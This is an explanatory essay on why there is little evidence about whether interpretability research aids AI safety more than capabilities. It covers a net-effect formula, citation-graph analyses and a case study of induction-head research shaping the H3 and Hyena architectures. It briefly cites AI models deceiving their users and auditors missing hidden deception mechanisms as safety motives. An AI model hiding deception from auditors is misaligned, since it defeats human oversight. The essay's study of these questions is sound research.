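# Why there is little empirical evidence on whether interpretability research helps AI safety more than AI capabilities

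## What is being estimated and what evidence would have to show

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI model computes internally and why it behaves as it does. It is needed because developers choose a model's architecture, training data and training procedure, but the procedure sets the model's billions of numerical weights. Developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that reverse-engineers a model's internal components and their interactions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes its aim as a complete account of a network's computation, perhaps one as explicit as pseudocode.

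Much interpretability research is motivated by AI safety. Someone who could read a model's internal state might catch a deception that never shows in its answers. But knowing how a model works also helps people who want to build more powerful ones, and researchers disagree about which effect is larger. Here, a safety gain means a reduction in the risk of harm from AI systems beyond what would have happened anyway. A capability gain means an improvement in what AI systems can do, or a reduction in the cost of making them do it.

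One finding can produce both, and superposition is an example. A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, and it would be easy to interpret if each neuron stood for one concept. Often a neuron doesn't. Bereska and Gavves give the example of one that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over an overlapping combination of neurons. In a toy model of this, a tiny network has to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. The more rarely each feature occurs, the more features the network keeps, though with some interference between them.

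A safety auditor can't tell from any single neuron whether a model represents, say, an intention to deceive, so the auditor first needs a way to separate the overlapping concepts. An engineer could start from the same published result and use it to improve capabilities. Bereska and Gavves note that packing many concepts into limited computing power makes training cheaper, so an engineer who understood the packing well might design a network that packs better.

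### The balance between safety and capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, put this worry in measurable form. They observed that a model with greater general capabilities may avoid mistakes that a weaker one makes, but may also do more damage in the hands of a malicious user. So a researcher who raises a model's score on a safety test has not necessarily made anyone safer.

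Hendrycks and Mazeika imagined a model A and two possible successors. Model B beats A on a safety measure and matches it on general capability. Model C beats A on both. B is the clearer improvement, because C's extra capability might help or harm. They called this extra capability a capabilities externality. More generally, a capabilities externality is a capability gain from research done for another purpose, such as safety.

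They proposed asking researchers to measure how much a new method improves its safety goal and how much it improves some correlate of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Their example was anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. Image classifiers get better at this as they get more accurate, so a method counts as safety progress only if it raises detection above the level that accuracy alone would predict. They showed that this can happen. The textbook AI Safety Book presents the same idea in *Safety and General Capabilities* as differential technological development, which means speeding up safety features and slowing down dangerous ones.

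Hendrycks and Mazeika also responded to researchers who said they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. Part of their response was that safety researchers can leave such advances to the rest of the field. This advice is sensible, but it awkwardly implies that a safety researcher who makes an advance by accident does little harm if the rest of the field would have made it anyway.

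The two-measurement test also fits interpretability badly. An anomaly detector can be scored, but a finding such as superposition describes how networks work and does not immediately improve any safety or capabilities benchmark. Its effects come later, when other people build on it, often for purposes the discoverer did not have in mind. An estimate of the effect has to trace the finding through those uses.

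### The net effect of one finding

For a single finding, the quantity to estimate is

$$N = \sum_{i \in \text{safety uses}} q_i s_i \;-\; w \sum_{j \in \text{capability uses}} q_j k_j$$

Here $s_i$ is the size of the safety gain from one use of the finding, and $k_j$ is the size of the capability gain from another. The sums run over cases of adoption, meaning actual use of the finding in building, training, testing or monitoring a model. The counterfactual share $q$ is the fraction of a gain that would not have occurred, or not as soon, without the finding. The exchange rate $w$ is the amount of safety gain needed to offset one unit of capability gain. The net sign of a body of research is the sign of $N$ summed over all its findings, which is positive if the safety gains outweigh the weighted capability gains and negative if they don't.

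The "anyway" in the definition of a safety gain and the counterfactual share $q$ have different baselines, so using both does not count the same thing twice. The size $s$ compares a world with a safeguard to a world without it, so it excludes the improvement in anomaly detection that comes with better classifiers anyway. The share $q$ depends on whether people would have built the safeguard without this particular finding.

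An invented example shows how the pieces interact. A finding has one safety use, with $s = 4$ and $q = 0.5$, and one capability use, with $k = 10$ and $q = 0.1$. The exchange rate is 1. Then

$$N = 0.5 \times 4 - 1 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 2 - 1 = +1.$$

The finding does good on balance, even though the capability gain is two and a half times the size of the safety gain. Now raise the counterfactual share of the capability gain from 0.1 to 0.3 and leave everything else alone:

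$$N = 0.5 \times 4 - 1 \times 0.3 \times 10 = 2 - 3 = -1.$$

The sign of the net effect depends on how much of the capability technique's benefit is due to the finding, and nobody has measured that share. Suppose the technique stays useful for five years and its benefit is spread evenly over that time. If another team would have found the technique six months later, the finding accounts for six of the sixty months, a share of 0.1. If the other team was eighteen months behind, the share is 0.3. A lead of exactly one year gives the break-even share of 0.2. To know whether the finding helped on balance, one would have to know how far behind the other team was on work it never needed to finish.

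One might hope that better tools will settle the matter by making the safety gains large. The formula gives a reason to doubt this. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, think it likely that what interpretability can do for capabilities is proportional to what it can do for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Write this as $k = cs$ for some constant $c$, with one use of each kind, and the formula becomes

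$$N = s\,(q_s - w\,c\,q_k),$$

where $q_s$ and $q_k$ are the counterfactual shares of the safety gain and the capability gain. The size $s$ now multiplies everything and can't change the sign. A tool ten times better would make a good finding ten times as good and a harmful one ten times as harmful. On this view the scarcity of capability gains so far, which Hobbhahn and Chan also report, is weak comfort, since it may only mean that the tools do not yet work well enough to matter to anyone.

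The proportionality is a guess, though, and Stephen Casper, one of the researchers whose opinions they collected, gave a reason to doubt it. He noted that techniques that make a network easier to interpret, such as bottlenecks and modularity, tend to make it worse at its task. If most interpretability research had this effect, $k$ would be small however large $s$ became.

In the formula, $s$ can be negative, which affects how to read any result. Barez and colleagues warn of false confidence, where an auditor examines part of a model, finds no mechanism for deception, and declares the model safe even though the mechanism is in a part nobody examined. They sort the risks of mechanistic interpretability into epistemic risks like this one, tools that fail in deployment, exploitation by attackers, and opportunity cost. Their categories do not include capability gain, although Bereska and Gavves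 had named it as a risk two years earlier.

Second, $N$ measures a finding against its absence, not against what the same people could have done with their time, so a finding can have a positive $N$ and still be a poor use of money. Barez and colleagues advise anyone planning a large investment in the field to estimate the marginal safety improvement against other uses of the same resources. That is harder than finding the sign of $N$, and comparing safety with capabilities does not provide the estimate.

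### Five unknowns

To fill in the formula for a real body of research, someone would need to know five things:

1. Adoption: which findings people actually used, and for what.
2. Size of gain: how much each use improved safety or capability, in some common unit.
3. Counterfactual share: how much of each gain would have arrived anyway, and how soon.
4. Exchange rate: how to weigh a capability gain against a safety gain.
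5. Coverage of rare large cases: whether the sums include the few uses that carry most of the total.

The fifth is there because the effects of research are probably heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare cases account for most of the total effect. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a small number of publishing decisions to matter far more than all the others, and they warn that five harmless minor publications are no reason to expect a major one to be harmless. Suppose that 99 of 100 findings have $N = +1$ and one has $N = -200$. The total is $-101$, but a researcher who studies ten findings at random has a 90% chance of missing the bad one, and would then report that every finding they studied did good.

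Which research an estimate covers also depends on how one defines interpretability. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), a study of how interpretability influences research on language processing, counts any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how models behave or work inside. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard for mechanistic work, which must engage with a model's internals and also intervene on them to establish cause and effect. The essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also counts free-form studies of attention (the mechanism by which a language model weighs other words in its input) and credits them with numerous fundamental improvements to models. Someone who uses this broad definition will find many more capability gains than someone who counts only careful reverse engineering, so the two can disagree about whether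 interpretability helps safety more than capabilities because they are counting different research.

Five kinds of evidence could bear on the unknowns.

| Evidence | Adoption | Size of gain | Counterfactual share | Exchange rate | Rare large cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Partly: a link between papers, often for unclear reasons | No | No | No | Wide for published work, none for unpublished use |
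| Case studies | Yes, for the chosen case | Sometimes, from published benchmarks | Weakly, by argument about who else was close | No | Good for famous cases, with no count of the rest |
| Experiments | No | Yes, on the tested task | Partly: the gain over the alternatives in the trial | No | No |
| Company statements | Yes, where a company discloses it | Seldom | Seldom | At most the company's own weighting | A view of unpublished use, but a selective one |
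| Surveys | From memory | Impressions | Opinions | Respondents' own weights | Depends on who answers |

Of the columns that data could in principle fill, the one for the counterfactual share has the least evidence. An experiment can measure what an interpretability tool adds over the alternatives in the trial by comparing a team that has the tool with a team that lacks it. But it cannot rerun five years of research without the discovery of superposition. Historians of technology face the same problem, so they look for near-simultaneous discoveries instead.

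Surveys can only provide opinions about the share. Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people in language processing, and most agreed that the previous five years of progress would have been slower but not impossible without interpretability and analysis research. In the formula, this means they believe $q$ is between 0 and 1. Excluding the extremes is useful, but the range is still too wide to determine the sign of the effect, since the invented finding above changed sign between 0.1 and 0.3. Mosbach and colleagues also deliberately left "progress" undefined to get respondents' own intuitions, so respondents may have had different gains in mind.

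The exchange rate is a different sort of unknown because it is a judgement. A survey can record the weights people use but can't show which weight is right. The comments under Hobbhahn and Chan's post contain several such weights, mostly implicit. One commenter approvingly quoted a writer known as 1a3orn, who would accept AI capabilities being six months further ahead in five years' time in return for tools that let everyone look into their models easily. Another admired the AI company Anthropic's work on transformer circuits, which analysed the architecture behind today's language models, but expected that publishing it had done harm. A third estimated that publication norms might change the speed of capability progress by around 10%, which could change the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%. That tenfold range comes entirely from prior beliefs about how dangerous AI is.

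The weight may also depend on how much time is left before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The forum post *Interpretability externalities case study* concerns a language-model design whose inventors drew on research into induction heads, which are components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in its text. A commenter under the post expected a solution to superposition to do net harm if AGI is far off and to look better the closer AGI is. So two people who agree on how a finding would be used could still judge it differently because they disagree about when AGI will arrive.

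Data can still narrow the argument. Given the other quantities, anyone can compute the exchange rate at which $N$ equals zero:

$$w^* = \frac{\sum q_i s_i}{\sum q_j k_j}.$$

For the invented finding with a capability share of 0.1, $w^*$ is 2, so anyone who thinks one unit of capability gain offsets less than two units of safety gain should consider the finding net positive. With a share of 0.3, the threshold drops to about 0.67. An honest study would report this threshold and let readers choose their own weights. If $w^*$ were 50 or 0.02, most people who now disagree about $w$ could agree on whether the finding was net positive.

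## Tracing citations from interpretability papers

Researchers can start to find out which interpretability findings people have used by counting citations in later papers, since reference lists are public and easy to process by computer. Mosbach and colleagues did this for natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, and also ran a survey.

### Building the graph

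They started with 9,248 papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences. They then used Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for scientific papers, to collect the papers that these cited and the papers that cited them. The result was a graph of 185,384 papers joined by 786,376 citations.

The researchers then had to identify which papers were about interpretability. Conferences sort submissions into topic tracks, and ACL and EMNLP have had one for "interpretability and analysis" since 2020. The starting set contained 477 papers from that track. Most other papers in the graph had appeared elsewhere and had no track, so they trained a classifier to predict a paper's track from its title and abstract. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, was 0.61 out of 1. Classification was difficult partly because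 many papers would fit several tracks.

Two of the researchers also labelled 556 papers by hand. The classifier never mislabelled any of these as interpretability papers, but it found only 42% of the actual interpretability papers. Mosbach and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because undercounting the field makes their estimates of its influence conservative. But the missed papers inflate one of their main results, because their citations to other interpretability papers are counted as coming from outside the subfield. So it matters that they repeated the count on ACL and EMNLP papers alone, where they had the real track labels.

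Semantic Scholar attaches two further labels to each citation. The intent label classifies it as background, use of a method, or comparison of results. These categories come from *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications* (2019), in which Cohan, Ammar and colleagues trained a classifier on sentences that contain citations. In their data, from computer science and medicine, 58% of citations were background, 29% were uses of a method and 13% were comparisons.

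The influence label, which marks some citations as "highly influential", goes back to *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015). An expert sorted 465 citations between computational linguistics papers by whether the later paper used or extended the earlier one, or only discussed it or compared results with it. Only 14.6% were uses or extensions. Valenzuela and colleagues then trained a classifier to find these from clues such as how often the later paper cites the earlier one, in which sections, and whether phrases like "we used" appear nearby. At the setting that found 90% of the uses and extensions, 65% of the citations it selected were correct. If the label in the graph is no better than this, about a third of the citations marked "highly influential" are not uses or extensions.

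### Who cites interpretability papers, and for what

Most citations to interpretability and analysis papers come from outside the subfield. Among papers with real track labels, 846 of the 2,283 citations to interpretability papers (37%) came from other interpretability papers. Other NLP topics are similar, and interpretability ranks about in the middle of all tracks by the share of citations that come from within the track. This is evidence against the idea that interpretability researchers write only for each other, but it doesn't show that their work is unusually influential.

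Mosbach and colleagues also found that interpretability papers are well cited overall. A few famous papers can distort an average, so they computed the chance that a random interpretability paper has more citations than a random paper from another track in the same year. In 2023, the chance was 57.1% against machine translation papers, and only the tracks on ethics and on large language models beat interpretability. They also measured how often a paper lies on the shortest path between two other papers in the citation graph, which indicates how well it connects different topics. By this measure, the median interpretability paper ranked second, behind the median paper on large language models.

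Among papers with real labels, 11.2% of the references in the large language model track go to interpretability papers, compared with 1.3% in the sentiment analysis track. Based on the classifier's labels, papers on machine learning and on efficient methods also appear to cite interpretability often. Efficient methods achieve the same performance with fewer resources, so citations from these papers might be a sign that interpretability research contributes to capabilities, although a citation may appear in only a single sentence of the introduction.

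Citation intent labels suggest that other papers cite the most prominent interpretability papers mainly as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. The most-cited papers from the rest of NLP receive mostly method citations. Many of them introduce datasets or models that later researchers download and use, such as the question-answering dataset HotpotQA and the language model BART.

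To look past the background citations, Mosbach and colleagues took the ten most-cited interpretability papers and found 456 papers outside the subfield with a "highly influential" citation to at least one of them. Two of the researchers coded the titles and abstracts by theme, and over 33% of the papers (more than 150) proposed a new method. Mosbach and colleagues present these as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability work does not influence improvements in modelling, and a few good examples are enough for that purpose. The 33% figure is much weaker evidence of how often interpretability leads to new methods, because it describes only papers that some of the most prominent work in the field had already influenced. Some of the 456 may also belong to the subfield, since the classifier misses so many interpretability papers.

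They also examined the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability. Of these, 22 had a highly influential citation to an interpretability paper. The researchers concluded that the most influential work in NLP acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them.

The split of 22 to 28 is rough. One false "highly influential" label is enough to move a paper into the group of 22, and one interpretability paper that the track classifier missed could wrongly leave a paper among the 28. The conclusion probably holds despite these errors, because even a correct label shows only that a paper used or extended some interpretability work, not that it succeeded because of that work.

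### Why the graph gives no net sign

None of the 786,376 citations is labeled as safety or capability, so a citation of a method looks the same whether it comes from a safety auditor or an engineer who wants a cheaper model.

The new methods among the 456 papers include some relevant to capabilities and some relevant to safety. Some are methods for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and they draw on an analysis of what those examples contribute. Others aim to reduce social bias in models and draw on datasets that test for stereotypes. A better method for in-context learning is mainly a capability gain, while a method that reduces bias is closer to a safety gain, but each counts as one new method in the 33%. The researchers noted that bias and reasoning are common themes in the influenced papers, while pre-training and new architectures are less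 common. This is the study's closest evidence on whether interpretability helps safety more than capabilities, but it is weak, because better reasoning is a capability gain and the researchers coded themes without checking whether any of the methods worked.

The bias example also shows how broadly this study defines the field. A dataset of stereotyped sentences shows how a model behaves without looking inside it, but it counts as interpretability and analysis research because Mosbach and colleagues' definition includes work on models' limitations and robustness. They also counted an EMNLP 2023 track called "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" as part of the field. When they coded the 50 most-cited interpretability papers by theme, the most common themes were analysis, new methods and evaluation, followed by explainability, linguistics and probing (training a small classifier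 to test what information a model's internal state contains). Mechanistic interpretability was not among the top themes. So even a perfect count of safety and capability uses in this citation graph would mostly describe research other than the reverse engineering that the safety debate is about.

Much of that reverse engineering is also missing from the starting set. The set leaves out the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and the interpretability workshop BlackboxNLP. It also leaves out forums and blogs, though Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have published a vast amount of mechanistic interpretability on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and company blogs such as Anthropic's. A paper from these places can still enter the graph if an ACL or EMNLP paper cites it, but the classifier then has to recognise it.

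The citation graph doesn't show unpublished uses of interpretability research inside companies. The paper introducing H3, a language-model design that drew on induction heads, cites that research, so anyone can trace the link. An engineer who uses the same research to change a company's training recipe leaves no link unless the company publishes, and neither does a safety team that builds a monitor from a published technique and keeps it private. Companies have commercial reasons to keep capability uses secret, but they also have reasons not to tell attackers how their monitors work. The citation data can't show which kind of use is more often hidden.

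### Citations without influence, influence without citations

Citation counts would be a doubtful measure of adoption even if every use appeared in a published paper. *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede et al., 2020) surveyed 9,380 researchers across many fields about 17,154 references in their 2015 papers. They rated how much each reference had influenced their research choices, from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without it) to 5 (it motivated the whole project). They gave 54% of the references a 1 or a 2. If the same rate held in NLP, more than 1,200 of the 2,283 citations to interpretability papers would reflect little or no influence.

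The lowest rating on that scale is a judgement about what would have happened without the reference, so the survey is one of the few citation studies that touch on the counterfactual share. But it covers only the citing paper, not what other teams would have done.

Nor can one correct citation counts by cutting them all by 54%, because highly cited papers have more influence per citation. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated that a reference with one citation had a 6.2% chance of having a major influence, meaning a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 15.6% for a reference with 1,000 citations and 20.6% for one with 10,000. Raw counts therefore understate the influence of highly cited papers relative to rarely cited ones, which fits the suspicion that the effects of research are heavy-tailed.

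Some of that extra influence comes from fame. In a randomised part of the survey, authors who saw a reference's citation count before rating its quality gave lower ratings to papers in the less-cited half than authors who did not see the count. A highly cited interpretability finding may therefore have shaped later work partly because it was highly cited, and without it another finding might have taken its place.

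Researchers also leave some of their influences uncited. *Problems of citation analysis* (MacRoberts and MacRoberts, 2010) examined the content of biogeography articles and found that most of the influences on them were uncited. Biobanks store biological samples and health records for research. *Quantifying the Impact of Biobanks and Cohort Studies* (2024) found that 41% of articles that mention a biobank in the title, abstract or acknowledgments did not cite the paper that introduced it. Interpretability software may be undercited too, since a researcher can use a tool every day and mention it only in passing.

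Papers cite the source of an idea less as the idea becomes common knowledge. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, searched the full text of physics papers for phrases that refer unmistakably to one discovery. They counted a hidden citation whenever a paper used such a phrase without citing the discovery's founding paper. Across 343 topics, the more often papers discussed a topic, the less likely they were to cite its source. Founding papers received on average about one hidden citation for each explicit one. The 1981 paper that introduced the theory of cosmological inflation had 8.8 times as many hidden citations as explicit ones, though Meng and colleagues treat figures for individual papers as provisional.

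Interpretability seems especially prone to hidden citations. Mosbach and colleagues observed that many influential interpretability papers introduce metaphors, such as the "residual stream", a name for the running total of information that passes between a model's layers. An engineer may think about a new architecture in these terms without citing the paper that coined them. Meng and colleagues found that around 60% of hidden citations came from papers that cited another work which in turn cited the founding paper. Following citations for two steps can therefore recover many of the missing links, but it also brings in a great many irrelevant ones.

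Overcounting and undercounting don't reliably cancel out. To know which way they bias the comparison, one would need to know whether safety researchers and capability researchers cite interpretability differently. Academics who write about safety may cite it out of courtesy more often than engineers who write about efficiency, which would bias a citation count towards safety. None of these studies of citing behaviour tested this.

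### Adding the missing label

The graph covers 2018 to 2023, and the field has changed a good deal since then. Mosbach and colleagues say that their results cannot show the impact of today's interpretability research. The number of interpretability papers at ACL and EMNLP grew from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, and the newest had little time to be cited before the researchers collected their data.

Language models have since made it much easier to read papers in bulk. Calderon and Reichart (2025), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, used one to characterise thousands of papers from the past decade and found that researchers outside NLP rarely use explanations of a model's internal components. This suggests that any safety or capability gains from such explanations come mostly through the people who study and build language models. But their analysis covers which kinds of explanation each field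 uses and doesn't measure the resulting gains.

Two other projects classify citations directly, but neither set of labels separates safety from capability. The website Impactrace (*Uncover Research Impact*) covers papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research. It labels each citation "impact-revealing" or "other" and uses language models to summarise a paper's influence. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) tests open language models on labelling a marked citation in a sentence as background, method or comparison of results, the same three classes that Cohan and colleagues used.

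Rewriting the instructions so that a model chooses between safety use, capability use and background would be easy, but dealing with its errors would be hard. Suppose that 1,000 papers cite an interpretability finding, with 60 using it for safety, 140 for capabilities and 800 mentioning it as background. Suppose also that the model labels papers correctly 80% of the time and, when it is wrong, picks each of the two wrong labels equally often.

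| True use | Papers | Labelled safety | Labelled capability | Labelled background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 60 | 48 | 6 | 6 |
| Capability | 140 | 14 | 112 | 14 |
| Background | 800 | 80 | 80 | 640 |
| Total | 1,000 | 142 | 198 | 660 |

The labeller marks 142 papers as safety uses and 198 as capability uses. The measured ratio of capability to safety uses is therefore 1.4 to 1, but the true ratio is 2.3 to 1. Two thirds of the safety labels (94 of 142) are wrong. Most of these errors are background papers, which are so numerous that a 10% chance of mistaking one for a safety use produces 80 false safety uses, more than the 60 real ones. Even at 90% accuracy, with the errors still split evenly, the measured ratio would be 1.7 to 1 and almost half of the safety labels would be wrong.

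An accuracy of 80% is realistic. The best classifier from Cohan and colleagues caught between 80% and 90% of the true cases in each of three classes. With six finer classes, the average F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.68, and some of the rare classes did much worse. Distinguishing safety from capability is probably harder than either task, because the sentence containing a citation often doesn't reveal the method's purpose, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may serve both purposes.

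If the error rate is known, one can correct for it. Let $e$ be the chance of each wrong label, so that the labeller is right with probability $1 - 2e$. For a true number of safety uses $S$ among the 1,000 papers, the expected number of safety labels is

$$(1-2e)S + e(1000 - S) = 1000e + (1-3e)S.$$

With $e = 0.1$ and 142 safety labels, this gives $S = 42/0.7 = 60$, which is the true number. The same step recovers the 140 capability uses. The corrected ratio is

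$$\frac{198 - 1000e}{142 - 1000e}.$$

The corrected ratio is very sensitive to $e$. It is 1.8 to 1 if the researcher assumes that the labeller is right 85% of the time, and 4.3 to 1 if the researcher assumes 75%. To estimate the labeller's accuracy more precisely than plus or minus five percentage points, people would have to label several hundred papers by hand.

The correction also assumes that errors split evenly, which they rarely do. Cohan and colleagues found that their classifier tended to mislabel other citations as background. A language model might instead label too many citations as safety uses, because many papers mention trustworthiness or safety in the introduction whatever they go on to do. If the labeller in the example did this with all 160 of the background papers it gets wrong, it would report 222 safety uses and 118 capability uses, even though capability uses are in fact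 more than twice as common.

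## Case studies of findings that were put to use

Unlike a citation count, a case study can trace how people used a finding and consider what they would have built without it. Few people have written long case studies of interpretability findings. The example they discuss most often is the influence of research on a component called the induction head on two language-model designs, H3 and Hyena.

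### Induction heads

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are Transformers, in which each layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head scores the tokens so far and copies information from those with high scores. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, describes induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word.

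Two heads in successive layers do this. The earlier head marks each token with the one before it, so "Lovelace" is marked "after Ada". The induction head in the later layer compares the current token with all these marks. When the current token is "Ada", it matches the mark on "Lovelace", and the head copies "Lovelace" into the prediction. This works even for pairs of words that never occurred together in training.

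Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when the model also becomes much better at in-context learning. They argued that the heads account for most of that ability. Their evidence was causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones.

### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

An attention head compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation. State space models instead keep a summary of fixed size, called the state, and update it with each new token. Their computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 they predicted language noticeably worse than Transformers did.

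Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two small artificial tasks. In associative recall, a model sees pairs of keys and values followed by one key, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", and must produce the value that belongs to that key, here 2. In the task they called "induction head", the model must recall the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. They tested models of two layers, with these scores in per cent:

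| Model | Score on the induction-head task | Score on associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS) were existing state space models. Fu and colleagues concluded from their failures that such models lacked two abilities: remembering a token that appears after a particular event, and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed the H3 layer to supply both. It computes

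$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big),$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three signals derived from the input (query, key and value) and $\odot$ multiplies them element by element.

In the innermost step of the formula, the shift model delays the key signal by one step, so the layer still has a trace of "a" when it reaches the "2" that follows. Multiplying by $V$ lets the value through only if the previous token was the right key. The diagonal model stores that value for the rest of the sequence. When "a" appears again, multiplying by $Q$ releases the stored "2".

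Two months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised this structure. Hyena alternates multiplications with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over all the earlier inputs. With two rounds and a particular choice of weights, Hyena is the same as H3, and with one round it is GSS. The team also reused the tests, describing their tasks as grounded in mechanistic interpretability, and made recall harder by enlarging the vocabulary to see how quickly each design's performance fell. Hyena matched a Transformer of 335 million parameters with 20% less computation. On sequences of 64,000 tokens, its core operation ran 100 times faster than a highly optimised version of attention.

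*Interpretability externalities case study* presented the two papers as a real example of a worry that had until then been mostly theoretical. Its author expected them to have little effect on how soon very powerful AI arrives, and thought this type of architecture unlikely to become the state of the art. The author still concluded that such side effects argue against publishing most good interpretability research, and suggested learning from how military researchers share work among themselves. The post also argued for publishing, because alignment seemed unlikely without very good interpretability and secrecy would slow the research, and it left the question open.

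### How much of the gain was due to interpretability

Fu and colleagues justified their two tasks with Olsson's argument that the ability to solve them accounts for most in-context learning. They also wrote that research on the mechanistic basis of Transformers had informed both H3's design and their choice of tasks. These passages are better evidence that H3 drew on Olsson's work than the sentence the case study relies on, which describes a construction "inspired by" that work. That sentence comes from an appendix explaining how an ordinary attention model can solve associative recall, and H3 isn't an attention model.

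One part of H3, the shift model, closely resembles part of the induction mechanism. The earlier of the mechanism's two attention heads gives each token information about what came before it, and the shift model does the same. Fu and colleagues note in their appendix that this attention layer approximates the shift matrix H3 uses. According to *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a 2026 post on the website of Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, the shift came from Anthropic's work on induction heads. So interpretability influenced H3's design, at least as its inventors remember it.

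Most of the rest came from outside interpretability. Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to a 2016 paper, published a year before the Transformer. They took the multiplications from linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation attention requires, and compared them to the gates in recurrent networks of the 1990s. State space models already existed. Interpretability contributed the shift and a reason to believe that a simple recall puzzle is relevant to language.

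Even that reason may have had little to do with looking inside models. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that researchers discovered the sudden gain in induction ability through behavioural tests, such as asking a model to copy a random series of tokens, and that interpretability only showed that the gain coincides with the appearance of induction heads. Anyone could have run the recall test on a state space model without knowing what an attention head does, but Fu and colleagues cited Olsson's argument about in-context learning as their reason for caring about the result.

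The size of the gain also depends on the comparison. Fu and colleagues trained several models of about 125 million parameters on the same text and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model's prediction is spread across. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| GSS | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | 19.8 |
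| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

Without attention layers, GSS trailed the Transformer by 3.4 points, and H3 closed 3.0 points of that gap, or nearly 90%. With two attention layers added, H3 beat the Transformer by one point, which is the result that attracted notice. But GSS with two attention layers had already beaten it by 0.8 points, so H3's new parts account for only 0.2 points, which is small enough to be noise in a single comparison. A likely explanation is that the attention layers can do the recalling themselves. The hybrid comparison probably matters more in practice, since *Mamba-3 Part 1* predicts that builders of language models will mostly use layers like GSS and H3 together with attention.

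None of H3's speed came from induction heads. State space models already needed little compute on long texts, which is why the case study put larger context windows at the top of its list. Fu and colleagues also wrote a faster algorithm for the convolutions, FlashConv, which they called critical for scaling to billions of parameters. It uses classical signal processing and knowledge of how graphics chips use memory.

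The counterfactual effect also depends on how soon someone else would have added a part like the shift. *Mamba-3 Part 1* names H3 and RWKV-4 as the first recurrent designs to use a version of this part, which RWKV-4 called "token shift". The post gives no interpretability source for RWKV-4, although RWKV-4's inventor may have known the same research. If the two designs arrived at the idea separately, the lead that induction heads gave H3 was probably short. A lead of six to twelve months over a useful life of five years would be a counterfactual share of 0.1 to 0.2, and this would apply only to the improvement in recall.

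The part's later history makes its useful life harder to estimate. *Mamba-3 Part 1* describes it, under the name "short convolution", as having become a core component of most well-performing linear models, meaning those whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The Mamba-3 team then removed it from their own design. When they put it back, performance got slightly worse, and recall on realistic tasks was no better. They suspect that other new components now do the same job, so the idea may have remained useful after the part was removed.

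Poli and colleagues credit interpretability research with a much larger role in Hyena. *Interpretability externalities case study* quotes their acknowledgement that the work "would not have been possible" without inspiring research on the mechanistic understanding of Transformers. This is hard to take literally, as a counterfactual share of 1. The quotation leaves out part of the sentence, so it names only some of those whom Poli and colleagues thanked. One of the three works it names, by Power and colleagues, reported grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training data. Researchers saw this in training results before anyone explained it mechanistically. Poli and colleagues also write that algorithms for multiplying structured matrices inspired the step from H3 to Hyena.

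In the comments under the case study, one commenter considered interpretability net negative because alignment is harder than capabilities and has fewer people working on it, so whatever interpretability discovers will mostly help capabilities. Another replied that this doesn't follow, because one more way to achieve something may not help at all if there are already many, but a workable way may help hugely if it is hard to find any. In the formula for the net effect, this means that the counterfactual share $q$ is low when many approaches to a problem exist. H3 fits this description well, since S4D, GSS, linear attention and RWKV were all attempts on the same problem. The second commenter acknowledged that alignment might be so hard that most interpretability findings don't help with it either.

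### Other claimed uses

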